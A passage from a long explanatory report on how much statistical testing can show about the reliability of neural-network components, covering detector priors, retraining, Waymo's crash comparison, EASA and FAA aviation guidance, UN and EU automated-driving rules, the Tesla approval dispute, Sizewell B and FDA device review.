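The pooled figure hides the poor result in fog. Herd and colleagues treat fog mainly as a gap in the data that calls for more testing or a restriction on use. If the 22 cases are independent, there is stronger evidence than this implies that the detector performs poorly in fog, because a detector that finds 65% of people would find five or fewer out of 22 less than one time in 10,000. But several people may appear in the same foggy image, which would make the effective number of cases smaller.

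The estimates for rare situations depend on the starting assumption. In fog, changing it from pessimistic to optimistic raised the estimate from 22% to 28%. The only case of a truck on a foggy night was a miss, and the method reported 33% instead of zero.

The choice of prior matters far more for a component that hardly ever fails. The standard prior adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each situation. After 29,956 failure-free demands, a pooled estimate of the shuttle's pfd would be 1/29,958, or about 3.3 × 10^-5. If the engineers divide the same demands equally among 100 situations, each estimate is about 1/302, and so is the average. The 99 extra imaginary failures alone raise the estimated pfd to 3.3 × 10^-3, which is 33 times the limit. At such low rates, the town would need either a carefully justified prior for each situation, or CUBICS to find weak conditions and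 a separate random sample to support the overall estimate.

The evaluation used a fixed set of images, so it did not test the method on a vehicle in service. Herd and colleagues list other limits. Old observations never lose weight, so confidence in the estimates may stay high after the detector has got worse. The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of features, and ten features with four values each give more than a million. If the weather is recorded wrongly, the situations look more alike than they are, and any situation that nobody listed is missing from the analysis.

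### Why retraining resets the count

Retraining can change how a network responds to any input, so the old version's failure-free test doesn't directly support a claim about the new one. Even if engineers are 99% confident that the new detector is no worse than the old one, they still have a good deal of testing to do, because Zhao and colleagues' calculation for a vehicle in a second city also applies here.

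Measuring "no worse" on random demands has the same drawback as checking a simulator against random real encounters. If earlier tests support a failure rate of 5 × 10^-5 for the old detector, the new one can add failures on at most another 5 × 10^-5 of demands to stay within 10^-4. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 60,000 demands, twice as many as testing the new detector directly against 10^-4. Running both versions on stored difficult cases is still worthwhile because it quickly reveals mistakes that the new one has introduced, but the team can't convert the result into a failure rate.

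The team can reuse some of the old work. The route recordings and their labels remain valid, and if the developers have never seen them, the team can replay them through the new detector as a fresh test. The evidence on demand rates and on the oracle may also still apply, but the scanner's catch rate may no longer hold, since the new detector could miss different people.

The town can justify a claim of "no worse" without new statistics by changing the design. It keeps the old detector running beside the new one, and the bus brakes if either detects a person. Every miss by the pair is then also a miss by the old detector, so the pair cannot have a higher pfd than the old detector alone, provided that the second network doesn't slow the computer down and the conditions of use stay the same. The bus will have more false alarms, because it now stops when either detector is wrong about seeing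 a person. Once the town has enough evidence for the new detector alone, it can remove the old one.

An argument that an AI system is no worse than a baseline is weaker if the baseline was never shown to be safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often compare an AI system with people or older software that nobody formally certified. Showing that the system is no worse then establishes only that the risk hasn't grown. Lee and colleagues also point out that many applications depend on AI models from outside suppliers, who may update them without notice. Operators of these applications need a contract that fixes the model version, because otherwise an update can invalidate the safety evidence without anyone knowing.

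### What Waymo's miles can show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published the best-known field comparison with human drivers. Its researchers, Kusano and colleagues (2025), compared 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with human crash rates in the same cities. The taxis had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). They had 85% fewer crashes of all types with a suspected serious injury or worse, with a wider 95% interval of 39% to 99%.

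The second interval is much wider because serious crashes are rare. The estimate and its interval correspond to roughly two crashes, where the human rate would predict 13. Two or three more crashes would have changed the estimate a lot, though even the lower end of the interval is a substantial improvement.

The human crash rate is harder to establish. Waymo reports even minor contacts, while many human crashes never reach police records, so the researchers estimate how many are missing. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, and a sober driver in a new car would be a stricter standard. Waymo's own staff did the analysis, although outsiders can check much of it against public crash reports. Because the miles come from many software versions, they support a claim about how the service performed over that period. A claim about the next version also has to assume that Waymo's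 updates don't make the taxis less safe.

Waymo's 56.7 million miles are too few to show that its fleet matches human drivers on deaths. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over that distance. Even if the fleet had no deaths, the upper limit on its rate at 95% confidence would be 5.3 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate. The fleet has driven much further since then, but matching the human rate at that confidence takes 275 million miles without a death. If the comparison counts all fatal crashes, any death increases the distance required, whoever caused it.

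## What aviation regulators ask for

An aircraft system needs approval before it carries passengers, whereas Waymo's taxis built up their record on public roads. That approval comes from EASA in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Both agencies want statistical results for the trained network and evidence of how its developers collected the data, trained the network and installed it. Neither accepts a measured failure rate alone. Both are starting with functions whose failure would do limited harm.

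According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, EASA writes general objectives first and then applies them to products, while the FAA works through individual products and expects general standards to follow.

### EASA's objectives

EASA's central idea is learning assurance, the planned steps a developer takes to show that it has found and corrected errors in the data and training, so that the network meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, handles new inputs and is robust.

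EASA set out its objectives in a March 2024 concept paper, which covers AI that assists people (level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (level 2). These levels describe how people and machines divide the work and are separate from the design assurance levels A to E. The paper is not law, and EASA warns that following it does not guarantee approval. But until formal rules exist, EASA can apply the objectives to a particular project through a Certification Review Item, which records how the applicant will deal with a new issue.

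Several objectives concern evidence that a statistician would recognise.

| Objective | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|
| DM-07 and DM-08 | The data meet defined requirements for completeness, accuracy and correct labels |
| LM-02 and LM-05 | The network reaches its performance targets on independent data that reflect real operation |
| LM-03 | The applicant has identified the training environment, and has qualified it if the safety argument relies on it |
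| LM-04 | Quantifiable bounds limit how much worse the network may do on new inputs |
| LM-06 | Converting the network for the aircraft's computer has not made it worse |

LM-04 comes closest to a failure-rate claim. For large networks, bounds calculated from training data were far too loose to be useful, so an applicant will get a meaningful number mainly from a held-out test. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the usual evidence as theoretical analysis and extensive tests on diverse and challenging data. The applicant must reweight results on challenging data before using them to support a failure rate.

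EASA will at first accept a learned component only if no part of it is at level A or B. Level B covers failures that could be hazardous, for example by seriously injuring a few people on board. The component must also have been trained offline by supervised learning, meaning it learned from examples with known answers and doesn't change in service. EASA set these limits because operating experience with such components is limited and there is a lack of accepted assurance techniques. The restriction on levels applies even if the network is only a small part of a larger system, because the network has to meet the full rigour of the level assigned to it.

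In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions regulators could ask applicants, including whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, how it links to the safety assessment, and how the operator will detect a decline in performance. The list does not include a required sample size or confidence level. EASA wants the amount of evidence to increase with the risk and with how much people rely on the system.

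Under the same paper, an AI tool used by an approved organisation needs qualification if a safety-related activity relies on its output and nobody fully and independently checks that output. If somebody does check it this way, the tool may not need qualification. This rule would cover a program that labels test images, so an applicant who replaces human labellers with AI may have to qualify the labelling program as well as the network.

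### The proposed European rules

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA's web page describes the proposal as detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The specifications cover assurance, human factors and ethics in general terms. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply this framework to the regulations for each field of aviation.

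That timetable looks tight. Public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and as of September, EASA had not responded to them or published the second proposal (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). Applicants therefore continue to rely on the concept paper and on agreements for individual projects.

The scope of the final rules will matter most to anyone planning a critical system. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a website for drone pilots, reports that the first proposal excludes systems that learn online and systems whose failure could be catastrophic, and that it has assurance levels from 2 to 6. If EASA is using the scale for air traffic systems, where level 3 corresponds to level C for aircraft, level 2 would correspond to level B, and the proposal would go one step further than the concept paper. An applicant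 should check this against the proposal, since an unsigned summary is weak evidence for such an important change.

EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June and invited comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. It also explores level 3 systems, which may operate with no human present.

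### The FAA's six characteristics

The FAA prefers to use existing certification processes and add new methods only where these clearly fail. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The first approvals will cover only learned AI. The roadmap also recommends gaining experience in lower-risk uses such as experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights.

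An applicant with a new kind of system goes through the issue paper process. An issue paper records a certification question that existing guidance doesn't settle and how the applicant will show compliance. The agreed method applies to that particular case and does not automatically become a rule for other applicants.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements. The examples in this table are invented and concern a network that recommends cruising altitudes.

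| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output matches the expected output in the modelling data | Average difference from the correct altitude in those data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operational design domain | Its advice for an aircraft heavier than the permitted maximum |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in actual predictions | Share of new flights for which the advice is poor |
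| Level of confidence | A quantitative statistical assessment of how good the output is | Upper bound on that share at 95% confidence |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes after a change in the input | Change in the advice when the temperature rises by one degree |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid inputs | Coverage of every permitted combination of weight and altitude |

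Expected error and level of confidence correspond most directly to a statistical test. If the network gives poor advice on 50 of 10,000 randomly sampled flights, the expected error is 0.5%, and the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 0.63%. The FAA's description of "level of confidence" could also refer to a score that the network attaches to each answer. Such a score gives no guarantee about the error rate unless somebody has tested it, so applicants should state which meaning they use.

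The FAA expects applicants to write requirements for each of the six characteristics and then show that the deployed system meets them. It sets no numerical limits, so applicants have to derive limits such as the 0.5% or the 0.63% from the safety assessment of the whole aircraft system.

### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace took a small neural network through this process. Its Recommended Cruise Level function uses the network to suggest the best altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins and the FAA chose this function because the stakes were low. It is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a Collins speaker said the company verifies each feature "by its behavior and its effect on system safety", whatever technology the feature uses.

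Collins began with a white paper that described the network's design, intended use and operational design domain. The paper documented how the company collected and prepared the data and trained the network, including its tools and settings, and gave test results to show that the trained network met its accuracy and reliability requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper. The method applies to several of the FAA's Technical Standard Orders, which set minimum standards for types of equipment. Being only one component of the software did not exempt the network from any of the usual assurance requirements.

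The case shows that a neural network can fit into the existing American process, but it is about the easiest case an applicant could choose. Level D requires no structural coverage even for conventional software, so the network's lack of meaningful coverage didn't leave a gap. Engineers can presumably also use the older algorithm to get the correct answer for as many test cases as they want, whereas people have to judge what a camera image shows. Bezzecchi and colleagues report neither the size of the test nor the error rate that the FAA accepted, so other applicants can copy the types of evidence but not the amount.

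### The joint standard is still a draft

Separate American and European requirements could force a manufacturer to certify the same network twice. To avoid this, a committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is writing a joint standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The standard could fill the same role for learned components as DO-178C does for conventional software.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the scope of the standard's first issue. It covers aircraft and air traffic systems, but only models trained offline by supervised learning. Applicants must still carry out the usual hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the result is above level C. Information security and human factors are out of scope, and reinforcement learning is left for a second issue.

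The committee had planned to publish the standard in June 2026. A first ballot in 2025 produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Its supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027. The delay matters in Europe because EASA wanted the standard in time to support its new rules.

The FAA's more basic objection is that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of evaluating the deployed model. This concern is fair, since a developer could follow every step of a training process and still produce a poor network. But the FAA still requires process evidence, because an assessor needs records of how the team worked to check that the test sample was representative and unseen.

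On one slide of its presentation, the committee states that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, which echoes the old dispute about software reliability. On the same slide, it describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The two statements are compatible only if "correct" means that the model's error rate stays within its limit. Under that definition, a model that makes one dangerous error in 10,000 uses can be correct, but an applicant needs a statistical test to show it.

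### Two FAA research reports

The FAA published two research reports on learned components in the summer of 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) covers work between 2021 and 2024. It assesses existing verification methods, run-time assurance (monitoring a system in use), and contingency management (preparing responses for when something goes wrong). It concludes that safety-critical uses need significant advances in assurance, and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

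In the July report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) attempt an argument at level A for a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft's nose pointing along the centre of the runway after touchdown. The system could help if the pilots were incapacitated. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate unit with its own neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. The flight management system combines the three estimates and steers through the autopilot. The report is research by GE for the FAA, not FAA policy.

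The argument has to establish three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to existing standards.

1. Intent: the requirements describe what the users want, correctly and completely.
2. Correctness: the system meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
3. Innocuity: anything in the system that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable effect.

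Innocuity is the hardest to show for a neural network, because nobody can identify which parts of the network the requirements don't need. Paul and colleagues therefore treat any network behaviour as a failure condition if it could contribute to a failure of the larger system. Engineers must identify every such condition and deal with it through requirements on the component or on the systems that receive its output.

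The premises rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Premise | Basis | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The training and test data represent the operating conditions | Statistics | How to check this efficiently for complex conditions |
| The network meets its requirements on separate test data | Statistics | What failure probability the result supports |
| An input filter rejects images unlike the training data | Architecture | How to define such an image |
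| The flight management system detects wrong outputs by comparing the units | Architecture | What happens when several units make the same error |
| The engineers have found every failure condition | Safety analysis | Whether the list is complete |

### What the runway data support

Paul and colleagues illustrate the statistical premises with an existing network and public data from a flight simulator. The tiny network receives an image reduced to 8 by 16 pixels and has three hidden layers of 16, 8 and 8 neurons. They report its squared error for distance and heading combined.

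| Training images | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning only | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Night only | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Training on all conditions greatly reduces the error at night, but that error is still about five times the average for the other conditions. An average error doesn't show how often the network is dangerously wrong. If the figure of 15.7 adds squared metres to squared degrees, it guarantees only that the network misjudges the distance by more than 10 metres in at most 16% of night images (15.7/10²), and the true share could be zero.

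Counting dangerous errors would give a failure rate, but the test set is too small for level A. Even if all 26,396 test images were independent and none produced a dangerous error, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence would be 1.1 × 10^-4 per image. The images also show only one simulated runway from a camera on the right wing, so they provide no evidence about the rest of the intended use, which includes other runways and views from the nose and left wing.

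### What the three units can catch

A single network can't detect its own error on an ordinary but unfamiliar image, because it has nothing to compare its answer with, so the architecture has to compensate. Paul and colleagues therefore require the flight management system to announce a failure if all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This catches unrelated errors, but not cases where an old centre line, visible through fresh paint, misleads two or three networks in the same way.

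An announcement also isn't enough to make the aircraft safe. In the hazard assessment, losing the steering function is catastrophic, just like steering wrongly. A pilot who hears the warning might take over, but one of the two scenarios has no pilot. The input filter has the same problem, since snow on the runway could make all three filters reject their images and leave the aircraft without guidance.

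Paul and colleagues acknowledge the main gaps by asking how engineers could quantify a network's failure probability, as they do for an ordinary sensor, and how to detect the network's failures reliably in operation. The sample requirements contain no accuracy target or failure-rate limit. The report therefore provides a useful structure for a level A argument, but the evidence for that argument is still missing.

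### What level A or B would take

The usual failure-rate limits for large aeroplanes show how much statistics alone can establish. The last column is calculated for the fleet described earlier, in which 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,300 hours a year with the same version of the network.

| Level | Limit per hour for the failure condition | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
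| C | 10^-5 | 300,000 | 33 days |
| B | 10^-7 | 30 million | 9 years |
| A | 10^-9 | 3 billion | 900 years |

These limits apply to failures of an aircraft's systems, while a software level only sets how rigorously the software must be developed. Regulators would therefore first have to accept a network's measured failure probability as an input to the system's safety assessment. The applicant would also have to define what counts as a dangerous error in each phase of flight and show that the test would have detected every such error.

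For level B, the network could run in the background while pilots fly, but it would have to go nine years without an update, which is a long time for a learned component. Adding a second, unrelated channel saves time only if the applicant provokes errors in simulation or staged tests, as with the shuttle's scanner. Suppose the aircraft makes one landing per flight hour, the network makes a dangerous error in one landing in 10,000, and the second channel misses one in 1,000 of those errors. Together they let through 10^-7 dangerous errors per flight hour. To show that the second channel is this good, the applicant needs it to catch about 3,000 network errors without a miss. The network would take 30 million landings to make that many errors, which is as long as testing the whole system directly.

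Level A requires even more from the architecture. If the three runway units failed independently and any two wrong units could mislead the aircraft, each could fail in up to 1.8 × 10^-5 of landings, since 3 × (1.8 × 10^-5)² is about 10^-9. To demonstrate that rate, each unit would need about 164,000 failure-free landings, which the fleet could complete in less than three weeks. But if some condition misled all three units once in a million landings, the system would fail 1,000 times as often as allowed.

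Replacing two of the networks with a simple conventional channel would make common errors less likely, but the applicant would still have to quantify them. British nuclear guidance recommends a figure of 10^-5 for common causes, which is 10,000 times the level A limit. The applicant would need evidence for a far lower figure, and EASA would have to drop its present exclusion before such a system could use any network.

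## What regulators of road vehicles, nuclear plants and medical devices ask for

Outside aviation, regulators differ widely in how much weight they give statistical evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) routinely authorises AI diagnostic devices based on measured error rates. British nuclear engineers use random testing to confirm a failure rate that they must also support in other ways. New UN rules for self-driving vehicles let the manufacturer choose what to measure.

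| | Automated road vehicles | Nuclear protection systems (UK) | AI diagnostic devices (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | No unreasonable risk, and driving at least as good as a competent and careful human's | A stated pfd, normally no better than 10^-4 for a computer-based system | Error rates low enough for the stated medical use |
| Statistical evidence | Simulation, track and road tests, with measures the manufacturer justifies | Thousands of random simulated demands without a failure | Error rates with confidence intervals, from patients' data |
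| Who checks | A national approval authority; in the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles | A team independent of the supplier, then the nuclear regulator | FDA reviewers |
| What else | Audited safety management, monitoring and reporting in service | Sound development, independent analysis of the code, often a different backup | Quality system, labelling, control of later changes |

### The UN rules for automated driving

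On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which do not cover systems that a human driver has to supervise. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), the forum added identical rules to two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The US, Canada and China are outside that agreement and voted to add the rules to a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. A UN official expects the rules to take effect in January 2027.

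The UNECE draft global regulation described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* required an automated driving system to be "free from unreasonable safety risk" and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The draft gave no failure rate. It relied on a safety case instead of a single performance metric, as the law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

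The manufacturer has four main tasks.

1. It runs a safety management system that covers the vehicle from development to the end of its use, and submits this system to an audit.
2. It tests the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on public roads, and shows that each kind of test is credible. A simulator's results have to agree with what real vehicles do, for example.
3. It writes a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence.
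4. It monitors the vehicles in service, stores safety-relevant data and reports what happens.

Authorities will therefore judge the manufacturer's reasoning more than a test score. When Japan's representative presented the drafts in March 2026, he said they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). This suits a technology that nobody can test completely, but it also means two authorities could accept very different amounts of evidence for similar vehicles.

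### Who is a competent and careful driver?

The human benchmark is open to interpretation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed text for the official guidance that would require manufacturers to explain how they interpret the benchmark, without presuming that any approach is better than another. A manufacturer may model a reference driver or compare behaviour in traffic. If it uses data on real drivers, it must select and interpret the data properly.

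The choice of reference driver can decide whether a crash counts against the vehicle. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 28 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 50 km/h and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. A reference driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops after about 24 metres. One who takes 1.5 seconds needs about 35 metres and hits the pedestrian. An automated car that hits the pedestrian fails if it is compared with the first driver but not if it is compared with the second.

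Crash statistics raise a similar problem, because they include drunk and distracted drivers. Suppose such drivers cover 5% of the distance and cause 30% of the crashes. The other drivers' crash rate is then 0.70/0.95, or about 74%, of the average. A manufacturer that wants to show that its vehicles match the other drivers needs about 36% more failure-free driving than one that wants to show that they match the average, and it also needs evidence for both percentages.

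The forum's working groups are still settling such details. The documents listed at GlobalAutoRegs (2026) include guidance dated 13 November 2026 and a European Commission study of safety performance indicators for the monitoring stage. The study used recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Its best indicator, the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving. This score is the chance that the indicator ranks a random crash as more dangerous than a random piece of normal driving, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect indicator would score 1. An indicator with this score can help engineers decide which recordings to watch, but it cannot replace a count of crashes, because normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most of the alarms would still be false.

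Some newer vehicles use one AI model for the entire driving task, from camera images to steering, which affects the whole approach of this reference. Japan's paper of October 2026 identifies three problems with this design: limited insight into the model's decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty in finding the cause of an accident. Such a vehicle also has no separate pedestrian detector, so engineers can't derive a target for one from a fault tree or multiply its miss rate by a scanner's. They have to test the complete vehicle against the much lower failure rates that apply at that level.

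American practice will differ, because federal regulators do not approve vehicles before sale. The US road safety agency is updating its voluntary guidance and has proposed a chapter on safety cases, but it will accept comments until at least 31 July 2027.

### The EU's earlier regulation

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, set out in Regulation 2022/1426. The regulation requires documentation from the manufacturer in addition to performance requirements and tests. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the documentation must show that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. The manufacturer must also have a safety management system and report on the vehicles in use.

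As adopted in 2022, the regulation suggested an indicative criterion of 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation, based on European accident data, and allowed manufacturers to justify other measures. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to support that rate at 95% confidence. A thousand vehicles that each drive 12 hours a day would take almost seven years to reach that total. Manufacturers can't do this before approval, so they have to combine simulation, tests and arguments about the design with what they learn in service.

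Eriksson criticises this arrangement in *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026), where he identifies three changes in how Europe regulates vehicles. Operational design domains limit where a system may drive, scenario tests judge the behaviour of the whole system instead of its parts, and surveillance after sale removes the boundary between testing and use. In his view, approval never resolves the uncertainty about safety, and members of the public become subjects of an experiment.

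The arithmetic supports him on the first point, since some uncertainty has to remain at approval. The risk this creates depends on how many vehicles the authority allows and what it already knows about them. Fifty vehicles driving 12 hours a day for three months cover about 55,000 hours. If their true death rate were ten times the criterion, the chance of a death in that time would be about 5%, and at 100 times the criterion it would be 42%. A small first fleet therefore protects the public only if earlier evidence has ruled out a very bad system.

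That leaves Eriksson's objection about the public's role. Unlike passengers, who can decide not to get in, pedestrians can't opt out. They can at least expect that somebody records the results, that the authority can stop the trial, and that people outside the company can check the figures.

### The dispute over Tesla's approval

A current European dispute over a Tesla driving system shows what happens when outsiders can't check. The system steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises, so the new UN rules for automated driving don't apply to it. Tesla called it Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and now sells it in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in April 2026 and asked for approval across the EU.

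Tesla sent European regulators an "evidence dashboard" in the same month. Reuters asked seven traffic-safety researchers to examine the company's studies, and *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports their findings. The European study compared cars that used the system, driven by Tesla's professional drivers, with all Teslas driven by ordinary owners in Europe. The first group had covered tens or hundreds of thousands of miles, and the second hundreds of millions.

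The first distance was too short to compare crash rates, so Tesla counted other events, including hard braking, hard cornering, automatic emergency braking, use of the horn and failure to use the indicators. The researchers considered honking and indicator use poor signs of crash danger. They considered hard braking a better sign, although its relation to crash rates is not well established either. All seven said the study provides no evidence for Tesla's central claim that the system prevents fatal crashes.

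Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions about its research. RDW did not comment on the European data but had already told Reuters that it did not rely on Tesla's statistics. Kirkham and Mannes (2026), in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data Secret*, report that RDW did its own "extensive testing" on closed tracks and public roads. RDW would not explain how it measured safety or why it concluded that the system was safe, because this would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets. Tesla had pressed for confidentiality since late 2024. Experts in European vehicle-safety law told Reuters that RDW was withholding far too much.

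Reuters also obtained correspondence in which Tesla tried, with some success, to influence the methods of the Dutch review. RDW replied that contact with a manufacturer is routine in an assessment and does not compromise its independence. The flaws in Tesla's studies don't show that RDW's tests were inadequate, but outsiders can't tell whether its evidence is good, and other countries are relying heavily on its work. In April, the road safety campaign group ETSC objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) to basing an EU-wide decision on a single national approval.

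In November, RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested, including a cut from 50% to 10% in the margin by which the system may exceed a speed limit, according to Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. Jakobi (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, reports that the European Commission requires further safety changes before EU-wide approval. The member states' committee has discussed the system twice without voting. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) dates the next meeting to 15 December, and Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, reports that its draft agenda is the first to mention a possible vote. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. By late November, nearly a dozen countries had followed the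 Netherlands in granting national approval.

### What outsiders need to check a comparison

To judge a claim such as "80% fewer crashes", a reader needs the distance driven, the comparison group and the number of crashes.

Suppose Tesla's professional drivers covered 300,000 miles without injuring anyone. At the American rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, ordinary drivers would cause an average of only 0.23 injuries over that distance, so they would probably have a clean record too. The 95% upper confidence limit on Tesla's injury rate would be 1,000 per 100 million miles, about 13 times the human rate. For deaths, the limit would be about 900 times the human rate.

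The meaning of a difference in crash rates depends on the comparison group. Suppose professional drivers have 0.5 crashes per million miles with or without the system, and ordinary owners have 1. Comparing professionals who use the system with owners who don't would then show a 50% lower crash rate, even though the system has no effect. A fair comparison would use similar drivers in similar cars on the same kinds of road, with the system on and off.

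Professional drivers also supervise the system better than many customers will. The test measures the driver and the system together, and an alert driver may correct most of the system's errors. The UN's separate regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, leaves responsibility with the driver and treats overreliance as a possible risk. If owners pay less attention as the system improves, they will catch a smaller share of its errors than the professionals did. The authority would therefore need to know how often the test drivers intervened and what would have happened if they hadn't.

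A percentage also says nothing about how many crashes lie behind it.

| Crashes observed | Crashes expected at the comparison rate | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 80% | from an 11% increase to a 99% reduction |
| 100 | 500 | 80% | from a 76% to an 84% reduction |

(The intervals treat the expected number as known.) A company could publish all of these figures without revealing how its software works.

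### Statistical testing at Sizewell B

The British nuclear industry used statistical testing long before anyone proposed it for cars. The computer-based protection system at Sizewell B shuts the reactor down when sensor readings indicate a fault. It handled 5,000 simulated demands, enough to support a probability of failure on demand of 10^-3 at 99% confidence.

Each demand in such a test is a sequence of sensor readings. The engineers choose a type of plant fault at random, weighting each type by its expected frequency, and then choose the starting conditions, such as the reactor's power. A simulation calculates how pressures, temperatures and flows change during the fault. The test equipment feeds these readings to the protection system in real time, and the engineers check whether it triggers the right actions in time. If each sequence lasted ten minutes, 5,000 would take 35 days of continuous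 testing on one system. The 46,050 needed for a pfd of 10^-4 would take 320 days.

As with low sun on the shuttle's route, random demands can leave a rare fault almost untested. If a large pipe break makes up one demand in 10,000, 5,000 random demands have a 61% chance of including none. A plant's safety analysis usually needs a failure probability for each important type of fault, so engineers have to test the dangerous types separately.

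The test was only one part of the safety case for Sizewell B. Analysts independent of the supplier examined the source code with mathematical tools, and others checked that the program installed in the system's memory chips matched it. Without that check, even a sound analysis of the source code might not have applied to the program in the plant.

### What the British nuclear regulator expects now

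The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has made this combination a general expectation for computer-based safety systems. Its assessment principles divide the argument into two parts. The first is "production excellence", meaning that the developers followed good standards, controlled quality and tested every function. The operator has to compensate for any weaknesses in that process. The second is independent confidence-building measures, in which people separate from the supplier examine the finished product and the tests. These measures include statistical testing and independent code analysis.

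The safety case therefore needs both a good development process and an independent examination, and a failure-free test can't make up for a poor process. The operator remains responsible for the safety case, and ONR decides whether it is good enough for the claimed reliability. If ONR doesn't accept the claim, the operator may have to collect more evidence, claim a lower reliability or add a different kind of backup, as happened with the UK EPR design.

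The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies the same principles to AI as to other technology and has no separate failure-rate rule for machine learning. It sets goals rather than prescribing methods. In 2024 it published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* with the American and Canadian nuclear regulators. According to the paper, the scrutiny an AI system needs depends on the consequences of its failure and how autonomously it operates. The paper advises developers to manage AI failures through the design of the surrounding system and to keep using established nuclear engineering practice.

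If an operator proposed a neural network for a protection system, statistical testing might be the easier part. The network would read perhaps a few dozen pressures and temperatures instead of camera images. Engineers already know how to simulate those readings and can use physics to work out when the reactor should shut down, so the network could go through the same 46,050 demands as any other program. Production excellence would be much harder to show, because the usual standards call for traceable requirements and code that people can review. ONR's principles allow an operator to compensate for weaknesses, but it is doubtful that this would cover a component that lacks most of the usual evidence. Operators are far more likely to start with a network that advises maintenance staff, backed by a conventional protection system.

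### How the FDA judges a diagnostic device

Statistical evidence is standard in medicine. A company that wants to sell an AI diagnostic device in the US usually has to measure the device's accuracy on data from patients whose data weren't used to develop it. The company reports sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the device identifies, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears, each with a confidence interval. For many devices, the company must also show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

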